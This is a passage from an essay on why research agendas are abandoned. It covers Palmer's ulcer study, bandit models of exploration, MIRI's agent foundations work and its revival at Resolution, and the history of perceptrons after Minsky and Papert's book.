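Radomski and colleagues suggest several reasons for the decline. Early in the century, bacteriologists had blamed particular microbes, including streptococci, but other researchers could not reproduce their findings. Edward Rosenow, who championed streptococci, thought the infection started in places such as the teeth and tonsils, and recommended removing the infected parts. Removing them was dangerous and often impractical, and by 1940 his theory had few supporters. In the 1940s surgeons began cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion, which worked well enough to make acid look like the right target. The number of ulcers among soldiers in the Second World War also drew attention to stress.

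Only some of these reasons are evidence. The failed attempts to repeat Rosenow's work were evidence against streptococci, but much weaker evidence against other microbes. In the terms used for alignment agendas, researchers had refuted an auxiliary assumption about which bacterium was responsible, while the core claim that some bacterium causes ulcers was still open. The surgery's success showed that reducing acid helped patients, but an infection could still have started the damage.

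The new history covers only English-language articles in one database from 1943 onward, and software indexed some of them without human supervision. It therefore can't establish when the bacterial hypothesis declined or whether it was ever popular. Citation records from the period are too sparse to measure Palmer's influence directly. Still, four articles out of 162 is so few that Palmer can hardly have been the main cause of the decline.

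This removes the best-known example of scientists going wrong because they communicated too much, and Radomski and colleagues doubt that anyone will easily find another. They also point out that when a mistaken result spreads widely, more people can notice the mistake. In 1940 Stone Freedberg and Louis Barron had reported spiral bacteria in ulcer patients and stressed the importance of the silver stain, and Palmer cited their paper. If bacterial research had been flourishing in 1954, somebody should have objected to his method. The lack of objections is easier to understand if hardly anyone was working on bacteria, because few readers would have had a reason to check.

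The revised history is therefore a better example of the simple bandit than of Zollman's networks. Researchers moved to the option that was producing useful treatments, and they learned little about bacteria from their work on acid. But research options are less separate in practice than in the model. By the late 1970s doctors were reporting that acid treatments controlled ulcers but that symptoms returned when patients stopped taking the drugs, which gave researchers a reason to look at other causes.

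Palmer's study shows that a refutation can mislead people as badly as a rumour. But he made a definite claim about what was in the stomachs of 1,180 people, and anyone with fresh tissue and a better stain could check it. After Warren and Marshall found the bacteria, other researchers could repeat their work and trace Palmer's error to his method.

### What a practical ending leaves unknown

The three researchers in the earlier example left no result to check, because their grant ran out before they could test whether deceptive models share a trace. Suppose they gave their core claim a 50% chance of being true. Ten years later, the reasonable estimate is still 50%, unless someone else's work bears on it. If they had run the test and it had failed, the estimate would also have stayed fixed afterward, but at about 9% and with an experiment to support it. People who hear only that the work stopped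 may lower their estimates anyway, and nobody has results that could correct them.

The team's difficulties also remain unexplained. Suppose the detector had missed the trace in two small models in the months before the money ran out. A successor wouldn't know whether to drop the idea, define deception better, wait for cheaper computing or spend a week looking for a bug in the code. The experiment the team never ran would have ruled out some of the explanations.

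Then the staff leave, and take with them whatever they hadn't written down. One of them may know that a labelling script counted jokes as lies. Another may have noticed that the detector worked only when the model gave short answers, and meant to find out why. Researchers seldom put such things in a paper until they have a result to explain, and this team had none. Staff can also take knowledge with them after a refutation, but publishing the failed test preserves part of it, because the team has to describe its labels and its detector.

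Later researchers can then make two opposite mistakes. A team that likes the idea may download the same labelled examples, miss the same trace and lose the same six months. A student who hears that the idea "didn't work" may avoid it, although it was sound. The second mistake is harder to correct, for the reason Denrell gives. The team may find the bad labels while working on the problem, but the student who stays away will never see evidence of having been wrong.

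### When finding out costs more than it is worth

A funder could reply that finding out whether an old idea was right often costs more than the answer is worth. Rothschild's result supports this, since the seller who never learns the best price may be following the best available policy.

The first example shows roughly when the reply is correct. After one failure, the chooser expects B to succeed a third of the time, so each further trial of B gives up about 0.12 expected successes compared with using A. Ten trials would give up about 1.2. They have roughly a 32% chance of going well enough to make the chooser switch to B. Averaged over all outcomes, they would add about 0.044 successes to each later project, so they are worthwhile only if more than 26 projects will follow. With 200, the expected gain is about 9 successes, compared with the 1.2 given up. A single further trial can be worthwhile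 with far fewer projects left. But with only five left, counting the trial itself, even one more try of B gives up more than its expected gain, and the chooser should use A for all five.

Short timelines strengthen the funder's case, because a field that expects only a few more years has fewer projects in which to use what it learns. But a team often counts only its own future projects. If it has five left and its field has 200, the team would pay for the trials while others got most of the benefit. Stopping can therefore be sensible for the team even when it is bad for the field.

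Exploration can also cause smaller losses than people assume. Harrison and colleagues tested two small changes to the policy of always charging the price that looks best now. With either change, the seller's total expected loss, relative to a seller who knew the true demand from the start, stayed below a fixed limit however many customers came. A research field has no such guarantee, because its experiments cost more than a change of price and its options are much less clearly defined. It could still pay a few people to keep testing an unpopular agenda, as Rosenstock and colleagues suggest, without asking everyone to do so.

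If even that costs too much, the funder is right to refuse the money, but refusing is no reason to lower the estimate of the agenda's chances. The chooser with five projects left is right to stick with A, but should still give B a 30% chance of being the better method.

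## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's foundational research, 2013 to 2026

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has twice given up a line of alignment research partly because its leaders thought the work was moving too slowly. According to MIRI (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the institute in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment.

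MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013. From 2017 to 2020 it gave priority to a different programme, which involved more engineering. The two programmes should be judged separately because they had different aims and ended more than three years apart. They are easy to confuse because they ran side by side and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares backed both.

### Two problems in agent foundations

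One of the oldest problems in agent foundations is how an AI system could trust a successor that reasons as it does. Suppose a system acts only after using a fixed set of logical rules, T, to prove that the action is safe. It tries to build a faster successor with the same policy. It can't check all the successor's future actions in advance, since a system that could would hardly need a successor. It has to rely on a general argument: the successor will act only when T proves the action safe, and whatever T proves is true, so the successor's actions will be safe.

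The trouble is in the middle step. Write □P for "T can prove P". The first system needs T to prove

□P → P

for every statement P that the successor might rely on, including statements nobody has proved yet. In 1955 the mathematician Martin Löb showed that if T proves this for some P, then T also proves P itself. (This holds for any T that can handle ordinary arithmetic.) If T proved it for every P, it would prove it for "0 = 1", and then T would prove that 0 = 1 and be useless as a guide to safety. So T can vouch for its own proof of a statement only if it can already prove that statement.

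A partial solution is to give the successor weaker rules, because T can include the assumption that some weaker set of rules is reliable. The successor must then give its own successor even weaker rules. A line of AI systems that starts with ten such assumptions has none left after ten generations, so the last system can't trust a successor. Each system can also prove less than its parent, although successors are meant to be more capable.

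Yudkowsky posted about this problem in June 2013 under the name "tiling agents", and the forum LessWrong still lists the post under *Open Problems*. Real AI systems act without proofs, and researchers have since broadened the question. Abram Demski, who worked on it at MIRI, describes it in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* as the question of when one intelligence can trust another. He wants to know when an AI system that can rewrite itself would keep the properties that make it safe, and when people can justifiably trust an AI system. A reply under that post says the hard part is trusting something at least as intelligent as yourself, rather than copying, because you can't predict it in detail and must rely on general principles, such as an understanding of its goals.

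The other problem is that an agent is part of the world it has to model. Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that traditional models of rational action treat an agent as separate from its surroundings and able to model them in every detail. That is roughly true of a chess program, which isn't on the board and can store all of it. But a household robot is part of the house, so its memory can't hold a complete model of the house, which would have to include that memory. The robot also has to allow for the possibility that someone will modify its parts or that those parts will work against each other.

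Such a limited agent also needs a way to reason about facts that follow from what it knows but that it has no time to work out. Standard probability theory requires anyone who knows the definition of pi to be certain of all its digits, but a sensible reasoner who had no time to compute the 10¹⁰⁰th digit would give each possible value about a 10% chance. In 2016 MIRI researchers proposed a definition of good reasoning about such facts, called logical induction. Roughly, a reasoner meets the definition if no gambler with realistic computing power can win unlimited money by betting against its probabilities while risking only a limited amount. The researchers also gave an algorithm that meets the definition but is far too slow for practical use.

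### The unpublished programme of 2017

MIRI intended the programme it began in 2017 to lead more directly to a working system. Developers produce most modern AI by gradient descent, which makes a long series of small changes to the numbers in a neural network, each intended to reduce its errors. Nobody designs the resulting reasoning, and it is hard to interpret. Soares, then MIRI's executive director, and his colleagues hoped to find different foundations on which people could build AI that they knew how to align. They published very little of this work. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee explains that the institute had kept research private by default because it feared speeding up progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

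In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote in MIRI's update (MIRI 2020) that the project had "largely failed", meaning, as he explained in the same sentence, that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep putting their main efforts into it, which in Laudan's terms is a judgement about pursuit.

Soares said he was uncertain whether the project had failed because the team carried it out badly, because the domain was inherently difficult, or because the underlying theory was flawed. Only the last of these would mean that the programme's core claim was false.

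He did know part of the reason for giving up, which was that the work was going too slowly given how soon he thought AI might match human abilities and how hard alignment looked. He argued that the field has a deadline, and that a team making slow enough progress does better to drop its project and look for one with a real chance of affecting the first such systems. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory. They thought someone might rescue the projects by correcting mistakes in the team's approach, but that this would take time away from the search for better plans. Some staff stayed to attempt a rescue, while others left or changed projects, and MIRI continued to support the work on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022.

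Lack of money does not explain the decision. By December, donors had given MIRI about $6.4 million in 2020, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy. MIRI expected to spend at least $6 million in 2021 and saw no need for its usual winter fundraiser while its plans were unsettled.

Outsiders can't choose between Soares's three explanations, because they have almost none of the results. Demski thinks secrecy slowed MIRI's research significantly by cutting off the feedback that public work receives, although some of his colleagues disagreed. He also recalls an assumption that if the researchers came up with something good enough, "something would happen", though it wasn't clear to him what. If he is right, execution was part of the problem, but he doesn't say which projects he has in mind.

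The MIRI employee who explained the secrecy also described an ambitious research push "of 2020/2021" as the right bet at the time, but said it produced essentially nothing. It is unclear from the public record whether this was the last phase of the 2017 programme, an attempt to rescue it, or something else.

### The agent foundations team leaves

Agent foundations research continued during this period, and MIRI's verdict of "largely failed" applied to the 2017 programme, not to this work. In the update announcing that programme's failure, MIRI named two pieces of theory as its most interesting public work of the year. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames drops the assumption of a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, describes how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses considered.

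The leaders' hopes for agent foundations fell later, as their timelines shortened. In the autumn of 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when AI would reach roughly human-level generality. The median answer was nine years, and one outlier at 52 years raised the mean to 14.6. GPT-4, released that year, had impressed some of them more than they expected. By January 2024 MIRI had made policy and public communication its priorities, and it doubted that alignment research would produce results in time unless governments gave the field longer to work.

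MIRI announced in its mid-2024 newsletter that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of June. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, had grown more pessimistic about such work yielding significant results "within the relevant timeframes". The leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or keeping it under MIRI's legal umbrella with its own restricted funds, but decided that parting was better. They called the team's work "stellar".

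One reader found it odd that MIRI had stopped supporting people who might work out how to align AI while it was campaigning for an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI. The reader reasoned that a halt would allow more time for alignment research, but somebody would still have to do it. A reply from within MIRI said that the leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular, although its writer thought it was good that the work existed.

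According to a footnote to the January statement, Soares and Yudkowsky both believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of mental ability. They wanted people to find ways of enhancing human intelligence first and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. They seem to have thought the problem too hard for today's researchers even with more time, so the deadline was probably not their only practical objection. But this too is a view about what people can manage, and a theory of agents could be correct even if it were beyond anyone now alive.

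Another reader asked for a postmortem on the work, and some partial accounts have appeared since. The employee who recalled the fruitless research push called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. This account deserves only modest weight because it is a few lines from an employee answering a donor's questions during a fundraiser, and it doesn't cover why the work stopped.

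### Dewey's doubts and the rise of language models

Some people thought the approach was wrong long before MIRI's leaders lost hope. In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, set out his doubts about what MIRI called highly reliable agent design, the part of agent foundations that seeks a complete and principled account of how an AI system should reason and decide. Dewey agreed with MIRI that existing theories were unsatisfactory and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. But he gave only about a 20% chance that a mature version of the work would significantly help people build aligned AI, even if the field did little else. He put the chance at about 10% when he allowed for other research that might serve the same purpose.

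Dewey's main reason was that he could not find a case where anyone had used a complete set of axioms for an AI system to fix a problem in a real system, or to avoid a problem while designing one. The nearest existing theory was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired them, but he considered that a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI was promising. He also thought that any approximation simple enough to run might lose the properties that made the theory attractive.

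Dewey gave some weight to the lack of support from other experts. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers to review five of MIRI's papers. It tentatively concluded from their responses that the research had little potential to reduce risks compared with other technical work. Most of the reviewers had described the papers accurately, and some had found work in them novel and impressive, so Dewey doubted that they had simply been put off by MIRI's unacademic style. But he also believed that MIRI had made a very significant advance in philosophical decision theory that few professional philosophers had taken up, so good work from MIRI could evidently go unrecognised.

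Soares replied that basic theory often helps by showing which tools suit a problem, and that early design choices can be hard to undo. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. That choice was still a major source of security holes decades later. Soares wanted designers to rely less on guesswork when making early design choices, though he did not expect anyone to prove an AI system literally safe.

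Events since 2017 have supported Dewey's doubts. He thought the theory especially unlikely to apply if advanced AI arrived soon and resembled the machine learning of the day, and much of his remaining confidence came from the possibility that it would look different. Dewey didn't break down his 20%, but as an invented example, it could combine even odds on those two cases with a 5% chance that the theory would help in the first and a 35% chance in the second. The leading systems of 2026 are neural networks trained by gradient descent. With these invented numbers, someone who is now 90% sure that advanced AI will be like them would lower the 20% to 8%.

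Later critics make much the same point, citing language models. One objects that the field's basic ideas predate the dominance of deep learning and are supposed to apply whatever the architecture or training data. Another compares the field to string theory and doubts its relevance, because nobody has used its idealised agents to derive a prediction about a real system. A more striking criticism comes from someone who joined the field very early and supplied the main result of one of its better-known papers. Commenting on Richard Ngo's *What just happened*, a retrospective on AI alignment, this critic sees little connection between agent foundations and aligning the AI systems now under development, and calls agent foundations "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy.

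People who followed MIRI closely disagree about what agent foundations was for, and how much language models count against it depends on that purpose. One commenter on Ngo's retrospective says the institute planned around 2013 to build a self-improving AI itself with a small team. If agent foundations was the first stage of that plan, language models have overtaken it. Another person, who helped write a paper on how the research might be useful, compares it to learning high-school physics in the hope of building rockets one day. On this view, the researchers understood that they didn't yet know how to build anything, and language models are one more kind of system that a general theory would have to describe.

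The argument is stronger against the 2017 programme, which was explicitly a search for alternatives to gradient descent. Even if the search had succeeded, MIRI would have needed to persuade the big AI companies to switch. That makes the programme look like a bad bet, although it doesn't show that no such alternative exists.

None of this casts doubt on the mathematics. If the core claim of agent foundations is that a general theory of agents exists and would help people align the AI systems they actually build, the critics have considerably weakened the case that it would help but said less about whether it exists. Dewey didn't want the work to stop. He thought funders should support enough of it that people would be reasonably likely to find out if it mattered more than it seemed to. This is the same reasoning as paying for a few more trials of option B, and Dewey thought MIRI was already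 about the right size for that.

### Few people and little time

Both of MIRI's announcements support the reading that the research was too slow, whatever its merits. So does the account of the person who compared it to high-school physics. According to that person, the researchers no longer thought they could design reliable systems before developers built powerful ones out of language models, because they had found everyone so wrong about the basics and progress so slow.

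Very few people had done this work. A commenter on MIRI's January 2024 statement guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed their own approach to alignment, and that many of them shared background assumptions. If so, their failures are far from independent evidence. MIRI also chose not to recruit for the agent foundations team in 2021 and 2022.

The same comment compares alignment to physics in the late nineteenth century. Physicists assumed that something in the universe must be absolutely at rest, and spent decades looking for the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light. Einstein then dropped the assumption, and special relativity followed quickly. The comparison is a fair reason to think that alignment might suddenly become easier, but it is less helpful to defenders of MIRI's own approach, because the ether didn't exist and the successful theory did without it. The commenter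 seems to accept this. They suspect that some of MIRI's most basic assumptions were wrong, and want more people to start from different ones.

Commenters on Ngo's retrospective also disagree about whether a simple theory of agents exists. One argues that intelligence is too complicated for anything like the laws of physics, so any neat theory of it must rest on absurd simplifications. Another replies that people could have said the same of motion before Newton, of living things before Darwin, and of mathematical reasoning before Turing, but admits that some fields have never yielded such a theory. This is an important concession, because people remember the sciences that turned out to have simple laws, and a list of them is weak evidence about the odds for a new subject. A third commenter makes what seems a stronger point, which is that hardly anyone has tried to find such a theory, compared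 with the effort that has gone into improving deep learning.

Agent foundations produced definitions, theorems and new frameworks throughout the period, unlike the silent agendas in the earlier example of 100. None of these results helped anyone align a real AI system. A sound theory could easily take more than eleven years to get that far with so few people, but a theory with no bearing on real systems would have produced a similar record.

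### Questions without agreed answers

A theory can be slow or fast to answer a question only if someone has properly asked it. The post *Agent foundations*, whose subtitle describes the field as "not really math, not really science", starts from the usual standards of math and science. A scientific theory has to explain something people have observed, and it gains support when it predicts something new. A mathematical theorem has to follow from its axioms, which needn't describe anything real.

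Agent foundations is hard to judge by either standard. A correct proof can rest on a definition that misses what people care about, as in the earlier example of the off switch. An experiment could expose the mistake, but the systems the definition describes may not exist yet.

Researchers in the field accept part of this criticism. Demski writes that confusion about basic concepts, such as human values, is still the bottleneck in AI safety, and he and others describe much of their work as "deconfusion". MIRI said in 2020 that research often stalls because people are looking at a problem in the wrong way or have no simple formal version of it to test their intuitions on. Researchers and critics also disagree about what the field studies. One critic described it as the study of idealised superintelligent systems. A researcher replied that the field studies what agency is and aims for a theory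 with testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and the critic asked to see those predictions.

But some of the questions were precise. The proof-based version of the trust problem was exact enough for Löb's theorem to rule out the obvious solution, and the problem of reasoning about digits of pi led to a definition and an algorithm. The charge of imprecision fits better where the research concerns human values or how much people should trust a machine.

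When a project aims to pose a question properly, the fact that the question is ill-posed is not a good reason to give up. A fairer test is whether the questions became more precise as the work went on. The questions about uncertainty over mathematical facts did. In the work on trust, researchers moved from a strict question about systems that act on proofs to a broader one about any intelligence trusting another. The broader question matters more, but it is harder to say what would settle it.

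### Taking MIRI's pessimism as a verdict

The commenter quoted earlier, who said that many people took MIRI's declared defeat to doom any approach like agent foundations, used to work for the institute and thinks that every serious approach to alignment needs a mathematical theory of agents. In the same comment, they credit MIRI with important progress but blame it for missing the chance to do much more. The faults they list include poor organisation, too little attention to earlier research, and a tendency to become an echo chamber. Most of these are failures of execution, which a better-run group could avoid.

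In another forum exchange, one participant made the inference that this commenter complained about. They argued that MIRI had plenty of money for technical research and chose not to spend it that way, and that the judgement of such an experienced group should carry weight in any discussion of neglected approaches. The other participant agreed that the work MIRI used to fund would probably not produce much, but would not extend that judgement to all agent foundations research, which included some kinds that MIRI had not pursued.

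The first participant had a point, since MIRI's leaders had seen years of unpublished work, but their pessimism was not specific to agent foundations. In 2020 they were also pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals they had seen, and giving up on their own programme did not make them think better of the alternatives. If such judges rejected 90% of sound approaches and 95% of unsound ones, their rejection would raise the probability that an approach was unsound from 40% to only about 41%.

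### Resolution revives the work

After leaving MIRI, Demski spent more than a month without a job or a grant and asked readers to support his research through monthly donations on Patreon. Others also kept working on related theory. For example, an April 2025 post listed on LessWrong's index page *Agent Foundations* builds on infra-Bayesianism. But for about two years, no large organisation supported the former MIRI team.

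That changed in June 2026 with the founding of Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment research (Pirate Wires, *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment*, 2026). Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of AI safety via debate, started it with colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. In its launch announcement, Resolution says that AI companies' experiments are unlikely to give anyone good reason for confidence before superintelligence exists. It plans to pursue several kinds of theory at once, use AI systems to speed up the work, and test the results by experiment where it can. It lists agent foundations as a promising area, under game theory. The founders expect that some ideas from such long-term agendas can improve the training of existing language models, a more modest use than MIRI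 intended.

In July, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, awarded Resolution $160 million. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* lists $108 million outright and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) calls it the funder's largest AI safety grant ever. In 2024, the year Demski turned to Patreon, Coefficient committed $168 million in total to technical AI safety, security and growing the field.

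The grant pays for a whole portfolio of approaches, and the founders say they know of none that is highly likely to succeed by itself, so it is not a late endorsement of agent foundations in particular. The changes by 2026 were mainly practical. The funder had far more money to give, and AI systems had begun to do useful mathematics. Neither change is evidence that a theory of agents will help with alignment.

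In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Jeremy Gillen lists the first members as himself, Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni. The team intends to continue in the spirit of MIRI's agent foundations team. One of its first projects is about trust and legitimacy, which continues work that began with tiling agents. Another is about what concepts are, and a third is a search for better foundations for game theory.

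Gillen hopes to use AI to speed up the research but doesn't know how much it will help. The team's work is therefore a partial test of Nesov's argument that AI systems could finish long-term work that people have started. The founders of Resolution say that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics and that current models lack the judgement of the best human researchers.

On timing, Gillen largely agrees with the people who let the old team go. Gillen writes that agent foundations, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and that delaying or stopping the race to build it is generally a higher priority. Soares and Yudkowsky held similar views in 2024 and withdrew their support. Gillen's team has resumed work and thinks there is still value in "continuing to chip away at the knowledge needed for alignment".

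## How to tell which reason ended an agenda

Gillen's team has restarted work that MIRI's leaders no longer wanted to support. Anyone thinking of joining such a team will want to know why the earlier work stopped. The published explanation is only a starting point, because people write these with an audience in mind. Six questions help to check it, though any of them can mislead.

1. *Can anyone name the prediction, theorem or experiment that failed?* If so, others can look up the result and judge which idea it counts against. If even the people involved can't name one, nobody has grounds for calling the agenda refuted. But a team that works in private may have failed experiments that outsiders never hear about, and a famous failure may concern a much smaller claim than the one people think it refuted.

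2. *Did the exit follow a result, or a change in deadline, funding or staff?* If the three deception researchers publish a failed test in March and leave in April, the test was probably part of the reason. Dates mislead when a funder hears the bad news privately and withdraws before anyone publishes it. A team's output can also fall because an exit is coming. Demski writes in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the decision process that ended his team took up much of his research time in the first half of 2024. From outside, that could look like a team that closed because it had become unproductive.

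3. *Would its holders resume with ten more years or ten times the money?* A yes suggests that they still believe in the core claim, but it costs nothing to say. Marvin Denicoff, who funded research at the US Office of Naval Research, had often heard that one more year or one more million dollars would have been enough, as Olazaran (1991) reports in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*. It helps to ask what the team would do in the first year and what result it would expect. A no is also ambiguous, since people may simply have found work they like better.

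4. *Do those who left still use its core claims?* People who have watched a claim fail usually stop relying on it. But someone can go on using an agenda's software or mathematics without believing its core claim, and someone who still believes the claim may have a new job that doesn't need it.

5. *Do outsiders with different interests give the same diagnosis?* A rival and a former colleague who agree are more convincing than either alone, provided they reached their views separately. Ten outsiders who all read the same critical book are worth little more than one.

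6. *When the constraint lifts, does work resume, and does it then succeed?* People who return to an agenda evidently don't think it was refuted. They may still be mistaken, and only results can show that the agenda was sound. Some may also return because the new jobs are good ones: Resolution advertises pay well above the norm for nonprofits and universities. If nobody returns, the people who knew how to do the work may just have moved on.

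### What *Perceptrons* proved

Neural networks are a good test case for these questions because most researchers abandoned them in the 1960s and later researchers made them work. In the late 1950s the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a machine that learned to classify simple pictures. A grid of sensors sent signals through fixed connections to a layer of "association units". An output unit multiplied their signals by adjustable weights, added up the results, and fired if the total exceeded a threshold. Rosenblatt showed that if any set of weights could do a task, his training rule would find one in a finite number of steps.

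Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked which tasks have such a set of weights and published their answers in *Perceptrons* (1969).

The simplest task that defeats an output unit connected directly to two inputs is to fire when exactly one of them is on. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t. The unit has to fire for either input alone, so a > t and b > t. It has to stay silent when both inputs are off, so t can't be negative. But then

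a + b > 2t ≥ t

and the unit also fires when both inputs are on, which is wrong. Training can't help, because no suitable weights exist.

One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. Both weights are 1, the threshold is 0.5, and the extra unit subtracts 2 from the total whenever both inputs are on. The total is then 1 when one input is on and 0 when both are, so the output is always right.

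Minsky and Papert proved more general results about machines like Rosenblatt's. They assumed that each association unit receives signals from only a small part of the picture, as in Rosenblatt's Mark 1, where a unit could be connected to at most 40 of the 400 sensors. They showed that a perceptron can't determine whether the number of lit points is odd or even unless at least one unit receives signals from every point. To determine whether a shape is in one piece, units need signals from more points as the picture grows, and from many hundreds on a 100 by 100 grid.

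These theorems are correct, but they apply only to networks with one layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert's "intuitive judgement" was that the extension to networks with more layers would be "sterile". They called finding out whether they were right an important research problem.

Many readers thought the book had settled that too. Olazaran's *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) argues that people took the proofs to mean that neural networks could make no further progress. It attributes this reading to the rise of symbolic AI, the rival approach of programming computers to reason with explicit symbols and rules.

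Olazaran's thesis goes further, claiming that in any scientific controversy one side's technical superiority results from its victory and can't be the cause. That seems wrong about the theorems, since they would apply to a perceptron of this kind regardless of anyone's money or influence. It is much more plausible about the step from those theorems to a verdict on all neural networks, because no proof supported that step.

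The book therefore gives a definite but misleading account of what failed. It refuted the hope that one layer would be enough, which was not the core claim of Rosenblatt's group. David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, complained in 1970 that Minsky and Papert had mistaken a "temporary handhold" for the final structure. He added that people can't see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots either. This is a fair defence of the perceptron as a model of human vision, but a weaker one of it as a useful machine, because ordinary computers could easily do both of Minsky and Papert's tasks.

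### Why researchers had already left

Two of the three main American groups gave up neural networks before the book came out. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University moved into signal processing around 1965. A group at the Stanford Research Institute stopped in 1966, when its funding ran out, and began building a robot. Only Rosenblatt was still working on perceptrons, and he died in a boating accident in 1971.

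Going by these dates, the book can't have caused the first two exits. But Minsky had been making many of the same arguments since the late 1950s and had consulted for the Stanford Research Institute group, so the arguments could have influenced people years before the book was published.

The researchers' own accounts suggest that the obstacle was instead how to train networks with extra layers, which everyone knew would help. A 1961 review explained that a network with enough layers could compute any logical function, but that nobody had a general rule for training it. In 1962 Rosenblatt listed the lack of an efficient training rule among fifteen unsolved problems. Widrow told Olazaran that his group "tried, and tried, and tried" to train more than one adjustable layer and never succeeded. The Stanford Research Institute group was stuck on the same problem.

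These people had different interests, so their agreement is good evidence that training was the main technical obstacle, but much weaker evidence that no training rule existed. Nils Nilsson, one of the Stanford Research Institute researchers, still expected neural networks to be useful someday, but thought his group had gone about as far as it could.

Widrow kept using the training rule he had developed with Marcian Hoff for single-layer networks, and engineers built it into modems and devices that remove echoes from telephone lines. A modem needed only one artificial neuron, so its success is almost no evidence about whether large networks can learn to see. Widrow's continued use of the rule also doesn't necessarily mean that he still believed in neural networks.

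Later agreement among outsiders was weaker evidence. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two leaders of symbolic AI, counted the absence of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for their own approach. But an approach that has lost its funding and most of its researchers will seem absent whether or not it is correct.

### Money and hardware

Rosenblatt's support came mainly from the Office of Naval Research. According to Denicoff, its grants at the time were about $40,000 to $50,000, while the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency could give hundreds of thousands or millions. That agency backed symbolic AI. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before 1969.

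It is less clear that larger sums would have been enough. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt from the same office, thought a large machine would have been pointless because the technology to build it properly didn't exist. Yovits and Denicoff both worked for the funder, so they had some motive to believe that more money would have made little difference, but the later history of computing supports them.

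*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks lost for decades because they need enormous numbers of multiplications that can run in parallel, while ordinary processors ran instructions one at a time and spent much of their time moving data to and from memory. The popular AI programming languages, LISP and Prolog, also suited symbolic work better.

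In the 2000s researchers began training neural networks on graphics chips, which companies had developed for video games and films. These chips do many simple calculations at once. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

In 1969, ten more years or ten times the money probably would not have been enough for Rosenblatt's group, even though its core claim, that layered networks can learn to recognise things from examples, was correct. The work needed about four decades and chips that nobody had yet designed.

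Researchers can also be tempted to blame hardware when the idea itself was bad. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different machines. A team that blames its computers should therefore be able to say which calculation is too slow and how much faster it would have to be.

The excuse is still sometimes justified. Researchers designed capsule networks to fix known weaknesses in image recognition, such as trouble with rotated objects. These networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the specialised chips built for mainstream networks. According to Hooker, a new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop. If few people return to an idea like this, the cost of suitable hardware may be the reason.

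### How neural networks came back

Many researchers returned to neural networks in the 1980s. Their main tool was back-propagation, which trains several layers by working backwards from the output errors to find how much each weight contributed. Hooker dates a published version of it to 1963, when Widrow's group was still looking for a way to train a second layer. The method may therefore have existed while the researchers who needed it were giving up.

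In a well-known experiment from the revival, a network with an extra layer learned to tell whether two inputs were different, a task that a single output unit cannot perform. It needed 2,232 repetitions of its training cycle. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) asked whether people should be more impressed that the network learned at all or that it learned so slowly. He thought enthusiasts were seriously exaggerating the power of the new methods.

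Papert's doubts were reasonable in 1988. The revival had shown that many researchers did not consider neural networks refuted, but it did not prove the sceptics wrong, because the researchers did not yet have good enough results. Such results came mainly after 2010, when deeper networks trained on graphics chips made large gains in image recognition.

The success of multilayer networks did not disprove the theorems. A one-layer perceptron whose units each see a small part of the picture still can't tell whether the number of filled pixels is odd or even. But the guess that adding layers would not help turned out to be false, as did the verdict on the whole agenda that people had based on that guess.

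### The motives behind stated reasons

People who close their own agenda have a reason to say it was too slow, since this suggests their ideas were good and they only lacked time. Their rivals have a reason to say it was refuted, because that frees money and students for other work. Either group may be telling the truth. An outsider can check by comparing the stated reason with what the same people wrote before they left the agenda, such as grant applications and progress reports.

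Minsky and Papert described their book differently as the popularity of neural networks changed. In 1981, when the field seemed dead, Minsky told a journalist that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared by 1969, but "our book put a stop to those". In 1988, when neural networks were popular again, Papert wrote that the book had shown "something much less" than the failure of the whole approach, and that more than half of it was about surprising things perceptrons could do.

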